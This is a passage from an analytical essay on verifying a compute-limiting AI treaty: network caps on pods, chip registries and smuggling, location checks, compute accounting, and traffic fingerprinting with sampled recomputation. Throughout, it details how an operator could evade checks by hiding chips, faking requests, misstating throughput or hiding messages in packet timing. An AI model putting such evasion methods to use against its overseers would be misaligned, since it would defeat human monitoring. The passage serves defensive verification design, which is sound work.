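| 128 H100s | 23 days | 7.5 months |
| 320 H100s | 9 days | 3 months |

No pod size solves this problem, because the fine-tuning limit is a tenth of the pretraining ceiling. A pod that can finish the largest permitted job in nine days can finish a forbidden run in three months without sending gradients outside the pod. The 32-chip pod would delay the forbidden run by years but might not have enough memory to fine-tune a large model. A cap works much better with a higher pretraining ceiling. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take a 128-chip pod about 62 years, so the operator would have to combine many pods.

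Adapter methods such as LoRA fit more easily under a cap. A 16-chip pod that can serve Llama 3.1-405B may also have room to train a small adapter for it without exchanging gradients with other pods. An adapter with 1% as many weights as the model would take up about 8 gigabytes, and the operator could send a finished copy to another pod in less than 15 minutes at 10 megabytes per second. Training one adapter across several pods would still be slow if the pods had to exchange gradients at every step.

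Reinforcement learning may also pass, because it mostly involves generating text, which needs little traffic between groups. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that limits on communication might hardly slow it. The pods generating text still need new weights occasionally, and sending all 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1-405B would take almost a day at 10 megabytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA. Scher and Thiergart point out that a cap would not stop pods from producing synthetic data for another model.

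A cap would therefore affect some of a state's lawful projects much more than others. The state could still use LoRA to adapt a chatbot to the style of its ministries almost as before. Teaching a model a national language by updating all its weights would have to run on one pod and could take weeks, although the whole fleet could do the largest permitted job in 3.5 hours.

The state could ask for a separate training area without a cap. Lucid Computing's design assumes that full fine-tuning happens outside the serving pods. If the example fleet set aside 1,000 chips with fast links, those chips could complete the largest permitted fine-tuning job in about three days. They could also complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so the verifier would need another way to check what they were doing. But it would have to watch 1,000 chips closely instead of 20,000, provided the caps on the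 other 19,000 held.

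## Can a state's chips all be counted and located?

Sensors, meters and network caps are no use on chips the verifier doesn't know about. Suppose the operator of the example fleet owns 20,000 H100s but lists only 19,600. The other 400 have no probe on their power cables, no limit on their network links and no declared work for anyone to check.

Proposals for checking workloads often assume that the verifier has a complete list of chips. One objection to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design on LessWrong for monitoring between rival states, was that it fails if a government and its companies can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. The author agreed that this was a very important problem but left it out of scope because the solutions seemed more political than technical.

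Four hundred chips are 2% of the fleet. At 40% of peak speed, they perform 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP per second, enough to finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 72 days.

| Chips missing from the list | Share of the fleet | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.4% | 1 year | 10 years | 99 years |
| 400 | 2% | 72 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 2,000 | 10% | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years |

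How accurate the count must be therefore depends on the ceiling. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP within a year, the verifier has to account for all but about 80 of the 20,000 chips. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, it could lose track of almost 8,000.

### Following chips or looking for buildings

A verifier could search for secret data centres or follow the chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart think following the chips is more reliable, because the supply chain is narrow and hidden sites may be hard to find. Low-communication training might also let several small sites do the work of one large one.

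Outsiders can often find and measure the biggest sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. But 400 H100s would fit in 25 racks and draw about half a megawatt, including cooling. They could sit in part of an ordinary factory, where a satellite image would probably show nothing unusual.

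For a site that small, the verifier may depend more on people. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which all have precedents and need no new technology, but they rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and a room with 25 racks needs very few staff.

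### From the factory to the scrapheap

Chip accounting resembles stock-taking in a warehouse. For a given state, the verifier calculates:

missing chips = chips made at home + imports − exports − chips found at registered sites − chips confirmed destroyed

A count of chips starts with figures from the factories. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out, so inspectors could watch all of the main producers. But a factory may not know who will end up with its chips. Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) from TSMC, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips.

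Import and export records provide a second check, because two countries record the same shipment. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the difference could also come from shipments that the two customs services classified differently.

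The next step is a registry that lists every chip's serial number, owner and location. Inspectors then visit the sites and compare a random sample of the chips with the list. If 400 of 20,000 registered chips were missing, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If only 80 were missing, the sample would have to be about 750 for the same confidence. That is manageable, provided that the operator cannot choose the sample or bring chips back before the inspectors arrive. But a sample drawn from the registry cannot reveal a chip that nobody entered in it.

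A stock-take can leave many chips unaccounted for. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips would have about five and a half times the computing power of the example fleet. Nobody has proved that they went to China.

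Even a successful inspection soon goes out of date. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly, but Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips in a list of alleged smuggling cases.

Some chips will fail every year, and the operator could report a working chip as broken and move it elsewhere. If the example fleet really lost 2% of its chips a year, a false report of the same size would look normal and would hide 400 working chips. The verifier could require the operator to keep every failed chip until inspectors had checked its serial number and watched it being destroyed. The rule would be cheap to follow, but it would also have to cover chips sent back to the manufacturer for repair.

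### How many chips have gone missing

American export controls offer the best evidence on how well such accounting works in practice. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, giving smugglers a strong incentive to evade the rules. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

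The group reached this figure in two ways. The first started from the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press reports allege were diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell, giving 700,000. Both calculations rest on guesses about how much smuggling is detected. For the first, the group assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of it.

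Even the total number of chips in the world is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected its ownership records after counting some of Oracle's chips twice. The error had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total, more than Epoch's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China. An official registry with serial numbers should avoid such errors, but none exists for the world's AI chips.

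Developers may already have trained important models on smuggled chips. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for tighter controls, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Nvidia Blackwell chips smuggled into China.

A treaty might track chips better than the export controls have, because the importing state would have agreed to the count. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the authorities there have had little reason to help American investigators. Many of the smuggled chips are presumably in commercial data centres that China could declare if it signed an agreement. But a government that wanted to cheat would have far more resources than today's smugglers, and could falsify its own customs records.

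### Checking a chip's location remotely

Between inspections, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering messages. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Using several servers can narrow down the area.

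The method works on existing chips, at least in demonstrations. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions one that used Nvidia H100s. The method's main weakness is the secret key, as Scher and Thiergart explain. Anyone who extracted the key could install it in another device near the registered site and have that device respond while the real chip was used elsewhere.

American lawmakers are considering such a requirement. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Supporters want to add the act to the annual defence bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip measures for that package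 on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but Congress has not yet passed it.

The industry has reportedly given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them. He says Nvidia never put this in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026)). Nvidia already sells a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could indicate which country a customer's chips are in.

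The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale and could give hackers a way into the chips. It compares the checks to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device with built-in government access, in which a researcher found a serious flaw in 1994. This danger would matter more under a treaty, because a state would have to let a rival's technology run inside its national AI service.

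The bill may also require less than its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's version would allow "periodic" audits instead of location signals. Regular visits would give smugglers time to move chips around, so Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, which would apply only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. It would not cover chips in the United States or chips made by Huawei.

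A treaty verifier would also need more precise locations than an export official does, because the verifier has to know whether a chip has left its registered building, not just whether it has left Malaysia. Moving a chip 10 kilometres adds only a tenth of a millisecond to the reply time, and normal variation in network delays could easily be larger. Cameras and seals at the site would probably detect such a move better.

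### Home-made chips and rented ones

If a state imports all its chips, other countries will have records of them, but a state that makes its own can keep most of the evidence at home. Outsiders' estimates of Huawei's 2026 production range from 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, according to Institute for Progress figures quoted by the Hudson Institute. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip and considerably faster than the H100, but even if each B300-equivalent is counted as only one H100, the difference between the two estimates is almost five times the size of the example fleet.

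Inspectors inside the factories could reduce this uncertainty, but they would also have to track how many chips fail testing, since an operator could secretly keep some chips it had reported as failures. They could also count other components, such as the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of computing production to fall sharply by 2028 if it cannot buy this memory abroad. Counting memory shipments would therefore give the verifier a second, partly independent limit on how many chips a factory could finish.

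Even when a registry lists chips' locations correctly, someone in another country can rent and use them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes how an Indonesian telecoms company bought 32 Nvidia racks, containing 2,304 chips, for about $100 million after it had secured a Chinese startup as the customer. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, together they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under 13 days.

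Epoch AI leaves this kind of rental out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally permitted it at the time. In November 2026 the Commerce Department released an interim rule to close a loophole in its chip controls (Dille 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). A treaty would also have to cover rented chips. Every host country would have to record who was using its chips, and a country outside the agreement could still rent chips to a state that had signed it.

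### How much could stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario estimates how much computing power China could hide despite an agreement with the United States. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of open questions, quotes the estimate from a supplement on covert projects. If both sides were competent and China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous proof. The 0.1% that optimists sometimes quote is the lower end of this range. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds the chips later.

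According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the plan, the two governments could control new chips by putting auditors in the few factories that make them. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records would lead investigators to most of the rest. The essay estimates that they could trace 98.5% of chips. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed sites that the other side could inspect. In a podcast summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox similarly say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large, declarable data centres.

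These percentages are judgements about a future deal, and the group says its members had different intuitions about them. They look optimistic, because smugglers have probably already taken 3% of the world's chips into China, which is more than twice the top of the range. The scenario assumes a much more determined effort to trace chips than anyone has made yet.

A small percentage can also be a large number of chips. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so 0.1% of them would be 200,000, ten times the example fleet. That many could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in three and a half hours and a 10^26 FLOP run in about two weeks.

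The AI Futures Project can accept this number of missing chips because its plan lets monitored projects keep training larger models. A hidden project would have a tiny fraction of their computing power and, by the group's calculation, would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under a ban on all training above 10^24 FLOP, no lawful project could outpace a hidden one, so the same number of missing chips would be far more dangerous.

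A smaller state that imports its chips would find it harder to hide so many. If the same range applied to the example fleet, between 20 and 280 chips would be missing. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take 20 chips four years and 280 chips about three and a half months.

### What a registered chip is doing

Even a perfect count would not show how the operator uses its chips. If 2,000 registered chips in the example fleet trained a forbidden model for two weeks, every serial number would still match and every location check would succeed.

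The count sets an upper limit on how much computation the operator could have done. The example fleet has about 175 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 700,000 of them. Once the verifier knows there are no other chips, it can ask the operator to account for those hours, for instance by matching them to the answers its chatbots produced.

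## Can declared serving traffic be reconciled with installed capacity?

The 20,000 chips in the example fleet provide 480,000 chip-hours a day, and the operator's account of them has to balance:

installed chip-hours = serving + permitted training + idle and spare + unexplained remainder

Baker and colleagues call this comparison of declared use with installed capacity "compute accounting". If the capacity left unexplained is too small for a prohibited training run and the other entries in the account are true, the listed chips cannot have carried one out.

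Each entry needs its own evidence. The chip registry supplies the total. For serving, the operator can log the model and number of tokens for every request at the gateway, where traffic enters the cluster. For permitted training, it can declare each model's size and number of training tokens, which together give the FLOP. Converting training FLOP into chip-hours is fairly safe, because efficiency does not vary much between large, well-run jobs. Baker and colleagues say that about half of peak speed is common. At that speed, the largest permitted fine-tuning job would take about 56,000 chip-hours instead of 70,000. Power meters can confirm that chips declared idle are idle. The remaining chip-hours are unexplained, and an error in any other entry changes this remainder.

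### Why FLOP totals fail

Suppose the state's services handle one trillion tokens a day, using a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 or R1. That traffic is far more than a chatbot for twenty million people would need, but AI agents use tokens much faster than conversations do. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a test based on real coding-agent sessions in which the median request has 140,000 input tokens. About seven million requests of that size would add up to a trillion tokens.

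By the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the day's serving takes:

2 × 37 billion × 1 trillion = 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP

At peak speed the fleet could perform 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in a day, so the declared serving accounts for only 4% of its capacity. Because memory speed limits generation, a verifier counting FLOP would find the other 96% unaccounted for even if most of the chips had been busy serving all day. Baker and colleagues put the speed of AI workloads at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of peak.

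The account therefore has to be in chip-hours, so the verifier needs to know how many tokens a chip can serve per second. Serving a trillion tokens a day, or 11.6 million per second, takes about 11,600 chips if each serves 1,000 tokens per second, but only 5,800 if each serves 2,000. The table shows an invented day on which 1,000 chips did permitted fine-tuning and 7,400 were kept available for busy periods.

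| Chip-hours in one day | If a chip serves 1,000 tokens/s | If a chip serves 2,000 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| Serving | 278,000 | 139,000 |
| Permitted training | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Idle and spare | 178,000 | 178,000 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 139,000 |

The operator could report the figures in the first column when those in the second were true. The 5,800 disputed chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in five days or a 10^25 FLOP run in about 50 days.

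### How many tokens can a chip serve?

The two sides would first have to agree on what to count. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) describes one day of DeepSeek's own service, which ran on an average of 1,814 H800 chips. The service received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. It reused stored results from earlier requests for 342 billion of the input tokens, skipping most of the computation for them.

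Each chip handled about 1,070 tokens per second counting only output, 2,770 counting new input as well, and 4,950 counting reused input too. At those rates, a trillion tokens a day would need 10,800, 4,200 or 2,300 chips, depending on which tokens are counted. A ledger that gave only a token total would therefore be almost useless, and the operator should report new input, reused input and output separately.

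Throughput also depends on how fast each user's answer arrives. A chip that works on many answers at once produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for the next token. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

SemiAnalysis has also tested DeepSeek R1 on several chips, using 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. The table combines results from its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* and its pages for the H200 and B300.

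| Chip | Tokens/s per chip when each user gets 50 tokens/s | Highest tokens/s per chip | Chips needed for a trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 74 | 1,376 | 156,000 or 8,400 |
| H200 | 982 | 2,965 | 11,800 or 3,900 |
| B300 | 1,779 | 15,868 | 6,500 or 730 |

H100-equivalents measure a fleet's training speed well but its serving capacity poorly. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, yet it served 13 times as many tokens when each user received 50 tokens per second. Memory probably explains much of the difference. At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek R1 needs about 671 gigabytes, so it fits on eight H200s but not on eight H100s.

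H100s can process many more tokens per second when more of them share the model. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) used 96 of them, some processing prompts and others generating answers. With 2,000-token prompts, each chip handled about 6,500 input tokens or 2,800 output tokens per second. Published results for this chip and closely related models thus range from 74 tokens per second to several thousand, a much wider spread than the factor of two in the worked example.

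Long documents also reduce throughput, because they need larger KV caches. On 288 Nvidia GB300 chips, DeepSeek-R1 reached about 5,400 tokens per second per chip with limits on response time and 8,700 without them, according to StorageReview. Wccftech reports a peak of only 226 on the same kind of chip in a long-context test. The tests differ in other ways too, but an operator whose users mostly submit long documents would legitimately need many more chips.

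### Setting a fair rate

A verifier could use the service as an ordinary customer and time the answers to check whether it is as fast as the operator says. The verifier could also run the declared model and software on its own chips, using a sample of real prompts, and measure the throughput directly. For a system like LMSYS's, that might take a hundred chips.

The agreement could then fix a rate for each model and response speed. At 1,000 tokens per second per chip, for example, the operator would receive a credit of 0.28 chip-hours for every million tokens. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming that the operator works efficiently, so that it cannot free chips for other uses by working faster than the verifier expects. But this would penalise an honest operator with mediocre software. If the verifier assumed 2,000 tokens per second per chip and the operator managed only 1,000, the operator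 could not account for 5,800 chips that it had used only to serve the public. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators become more efficient, and perhaps paying them. That seems reasonable, though the help would also make a rival's AI industry more productive.

Any fixed rate of tokens per chip would soon be out of date. Between two rounds of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, DeepSeek-R1's throughput under response-time limits rose from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens per second per chip on the same type of NVIDIA system (*NVIDIA Sets New MLPerf Inference Records*). NVIDIA attributes part of its gains to software that predicts several tokens at once. Serving performance can improve even faster for new models. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement for DeepSeek V4 in 26 days.

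If the operator of the example fleet achieved a gain like the one in MLPerf and did not report it, about 7,400 of the fleet's 11,600 serving chips would become free, but the declared traffic would still appear to account for all of them. The verifier would therefore have to repeat its measurements every few weeks, and more often after a new model came out.

An operator with several kinds of chip could also overstate the chip-hours its work needed. One kind may be better at reading prompts and another at writing answers, and the operator could claim to have assigned each job to the less suitable kind. Baker and colleagues would credit only the chip-hours needed under an approximately efficient assignment.

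### How much spare capacity is normal?

Even if the rate is exactly right, the operator could declare too many spare chips. It needs some because traffic rises and falls. *ROSE* (2026) finds that the busiest minute in a production service has 1.7 times the day's average traffic. *MOLT* (2026) gives weekly peaks of 1.7 times the average for a conversation service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, 3.0 for a coding service and 4.1 in another trace, BurstGPT. DeepSeek's own service used 278 eight-chip servers at its peak and about 227 on average.

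The table applies these ratios to the example fleet, assuming that all 20,000 chips are busy at the peak and that the number of chips needed is proportional to traffic.

| Pattern of demand | Peak divided by average | Chips free on average | Time for 10^25 FLOP on that many chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, one day | 1.2 | 3,700 | 78 days |
| Production service, one day | 1.7 | 8,200 | 35 days |
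| Azure coding service, one week | 3.0 | 13,300 | 22 days |
| BurstGPT, one week | 4.1 | 15,100 | 19 days |

All four patterns would leave enough spare chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP within three months, if the operator could use them efficiently.

The number of chips needed can grow more slowly than traffic, because larger fleets absorb random bursts more easily. In simulations, *inference-fleet-sim* (2026) found that 16 times as much traffic needed only 5.75 times as many chips. A verifier should therefore allow a national fleet a smaller share of spare chips than a small service.

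Some companies leave far more capacity unused. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1,000 little-used AI services at the Chinese company Ant Group, running on roughly 4,000 H20 chips. About 3,000 of the chips received no valid traffic. The company kept those services running so that it could return to older versions or do further tests. On the 1,100 chips with traffic in an ordinary week, other work could have used at most 38% to 46% of the time. A popular chatbot would leave much less capacity unused than these services, but a government with hundreds of small applications might honestly report a similar share.

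Chips that are serving users also have spare capacity. When *ROSE* replayed a day of production requests on eight H800s, the chips used an average of 18.9% of their computing capacity. A replay in *Global Simulation-Guided Dynamic Operator Scheduling for Efficient Multi-Tenant Model Serving* (2026) averaged 64.0%. Operators often leave slack on purpose, and *MOLT* cites a platform that by default adds chips to keep utilisation at 60%. This slack appears in the account as low throughput in the serving entry.

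Spare chips can also switch workloads quickly. Shi and colleagues keep an unused model's weights in the server's ordinary memory, which lets a large model resume serving in about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes for a cold start. DeepSeek already moves servers to research and training at night, when fewer people use its models. Peak traffic is therefore a weak explanation for a spare chip unless the verifier can see that the chip stayed idle.

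One solution is to require the operator to switch off most of its spare chips. Four traces in *Global Simulation-Guided Dynamic Operator Scheduling for Efficient Multi-Tenant Model Serving* share the same busy periods, beginning at 8:00, 14:00 and 19:00. An operator with traffic this regular could turn chips on shortly before each busy period and keep only a small reserve running for unexpected demand. The rule would be a small burden on the operator, and inspectors could use a power meter to check compliance.

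### Fake requests

An operator could also pad the account with requests that no real user made. Inventing log entries uses no chips, but recomputing a sample of the recorded answers may expose them. If the operator runs the fake requests, the answers are genuine, but producing them uses chips. The requests then free up chips only if they use less computation than the account attributes to them.

Fake requests could take much less chip time than real ones, because nobody is waiting for the answers. Suppose the verifier credits traffic at 982 tokens per second per chip, the H200's rate when each user gets 50 tokens per second, while the fake requests run at the chip's maximum of 2,965. Each chip running them then earns credit for three, which frees two others. Freeing 2,000 chips this way would occupy another 990 and add about 250 billion tokens a day, a quarter of what the real services handle.

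A fraud of that size should be easy to find if the verifier can tell which requests are real. If a fifth of the requests were fake, a random sample of 14 would include at least one fake with 95% probability. Baker and colleagues propose know-your-customer checks on a sample of small users, whom the operator could otherwise invent. Larger customers could keep their own logs, which the verifier could compare with the operator's.

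A company would struggle to fake both sets of records because its customers are independent. A state has more control, since it can issue identity documents and runs the ministries that may be the service's largest customers. Inspectors might also have to question people about medical or legal conversations, so the state could refuse the checks on legitimate privacy grounds.

Broader comparisons would need less personal information. A trillion tokens a day for twenty million people is 50,000 tokens each, which would be surprising for a chatbot but plausible for a country that uses many AI agents. Paid services also leave billing records to compare with declared traffic. Public traffic should follow working hours and holidays, while traffic added to fill spare capacity might peak at night. These checks would not be certain to expose a careful operator, but an operator faking traffic would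 have to keep several sets of invented records consistent for months.

The operator could instead answer real requests with a model that needs less compute than the one it declared. Baker and colleagues warn that small users might not notice a somewhat smaller model. The token count would be accurate, but too many chip-hours would be attributed to each token.

Serving chips with spare capacity can also generate attempts at reinforcement-learning tasks, as in *ROSE*. Matching declared traffic to installed capacity cannot show whether the operator later trained a model on those attempts, so the ledger needs to record what happened to the output.

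### Verified compute disclosures

In November 2026 researchers at the AI Futures Project proposed a ledger of this kind for AI companies in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). Companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power among research, serving customers and other uses, and outside auditors would check the reports. Like a treaty verifier, the auditors would have to both check declared work and rule out undeclared use. Lifland argues that almost any plan to slow AI development needs both checks, because a company could otherwise break the rules on unmonitored chips.

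*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a ledger in which every entry would give the chip-hours, the chip type and the time, along with information that depends on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | What else the ledger would record |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, and any other jobs it started |
| Serving customers | Customer's account, model, tokens, and whether the output feeds into training |
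| Internal use of models | Account, model, tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | Owner, model, tokens, and the work it was monitoring |

The ledger would also keep transcripts, except those of customers whose contracts forbid storing their data. The company would convert all its chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents and classify each job by whether it helps make AI more capable. A separate idle category would cover spare chips, breakdowns and racks not yet in use. In the proposal's example, idle chips make up 7% of the total, far less than in the Ant Group services.

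The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with an error estimate and a list of discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as not improving AI capabilities. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, for instance by including the reports in financial disclosures.

Larsen and Dean (2026) say that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat. Their main worries include work done on outside chips and capability research labelled as something else. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. The 6% figure is an estimate for a system that nobody has built. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they write that they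 are "not very confident in any given detail".

### Is a 6% error small enough?

It may be possible to reconcile declared serving traffic with installed capacity closely enough for the purpose Dean and Larsen have in mind. They consider a plan that limits capability research to 15% of a company's computing power. If the error meant that the true share was 21%, it would still be well below the 64% in their example without a limit.

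A treaty ceiling allows less error. In the example fleet, 6% is 1,200 chips, which would take 24 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, eight months to reach 10^25 and more than six years to reach 10^26. As with chips missing from the registry, ruling out a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year would require an error below about 0.4%, and ruling out a run of 10^25 would require one below about 4%. A 6% error is small enough for a ceiling of 10^26, but only in a fleet of roughly this size. In a fleet ten times larger, the unexplained chips could complete a run of 10^26 in eight months.

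The error would probably also be larger for a state than for a company. Courts can punish executives who sign false accounts, and auditors can compare a company's records with those of its suppliers and customers. A government that wanted to cheat could pressure the courts, auditors, suppliers and customers.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals such as the shares of training and inference don't provide enough information to rule out secret development. It calls for job-level evidence that the operator cannot alter later. This is a strong objection to relying on the published disclosures alone. It is weaker against the audit, because the ledger contains an entry for each job. However, those entries are only the operator's claims unless independent evidence confirms them.

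Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a state's declarations are both correct and complete, and Baker and colleagues based their framework for AI on that distinction. When findings at a nuclear facility are ambiguous, the agency can measure the facility's whole stock again, though this is slow and expensive. AI inspectors can recount chips, but they have no way to remeasure the chip-hours used last month, so if that month's records are inadequate, they may never establish what the chips did.

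The operator and the verifier can still test a disputed claim about throughput. If the operator says it needs 11,600 chips for serving and the verifier believes 5,800 are enough, they could agree to switch off a few thousand for a day. If the service still handled its usual traffic at its usual speed, that would show the operator had claimed too many. A slowdown would be weaker evidence, since the operator could have caused it deliberately. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then investigating the site more closely, and stopping clusters only in extreme cases. But a training run that needs five days on the disputed chips might finish before the verifier even asks for an explanation.

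## Can inspectors check that the declared work is what was run?

If the operator of the example fleet reports that it used 1,000 chips on Tuesday to answer questions from clinics, inspectors could rerun some of those questions on the same model and check whether the answers match. Researchers call this recomputation. It counts as evidence only if the operator could not alter the record after Tuesday or guess which questions the inspectors would pick. The operator will also insist that no foreign government reads the patients' questions.

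The most detailed design for meeting these conditions separates recording from checking. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the recording equipment, and *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes the system around it.

### Recording the traffic

The operator first removes all of the cluster's connections to the outside world except a few cables. Guards, cameras and radio sensors monitor for any other connection. Each remaining cable runs through a network tap, a device that monitors all data entering or leaving the cluster.

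The tap calculates a hash, a short string of digits, from each small batch of data. The same data always give the same hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. The tap sends the verifier only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data and a manifest that matches the hashes to particular requests. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment, because the operator can no longer change the record without the verifier noticing.

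Each side has reason to suspect the other's equipment. The verifier might use its tap to smuggle out patients' questions, so the fibre that carries the hashes has a passive splitter, made of fused glass strands, which gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator recalculates the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving. The operator might hide messages in outgoing traffic, for instance in the timing of data packets or in header fields that can hold arbitrary numbers. The device therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites those fields with random numbers. To prevent either side from controlling these numbers, each commits to one of its own, both then reveal them, and the device combines the two.

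With this arrangement, the two states never have to trust the same chip. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple circuits. Someone at the factory can sabotage a chip by altering the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. A glass splitter has no circuits to sabotage, and inspectors from both sides can examine it.

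The operator has to store a lot of data. Chatbots usually send each token (a word or part of a word) in its own packet of about 200 bytes. If the example fleet handles a trillion tokens a day and about a fifth are output, as in DeepSeek's service, the answers alone would take up 40 terabytes a day. Cankaya and colleagues consider storage on this scale a negligible part of a data centre's cost.

They have not yet built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other groups' equipment already does similar work at that speed. They expect a small demonstration to cost roughly as much as paying a few engineers for a few months. Cankaya thinks operators will accept the full system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, which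 would be about $6 million for the example fleet.

### Opening a random sample

Days or months later, the verifier asks to check some of the records. The check takes place in a sealed facility on the operator's own site:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice into the facility over a link that carries data only one way.
2. The operator supplies the original data, the manifest entries and the settings of the calculation, such as the software version and which requests the chips processed together.
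3. Two separate computers, one trusted by each side, check that the data match the hashes.
4. Each computer has the declared model process the recorded input again and compares the result with the recorded output.
5. Each checks that the work followed the rules, for example that the model was on an approved list.
6. If the two computers agree, the facility releases a verdict but none of the underlying text.

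If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the model gives a different output, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, so inspectors have to investigate. If the two computers produce different results, the facility releases no verdict and both sides look for the cause.

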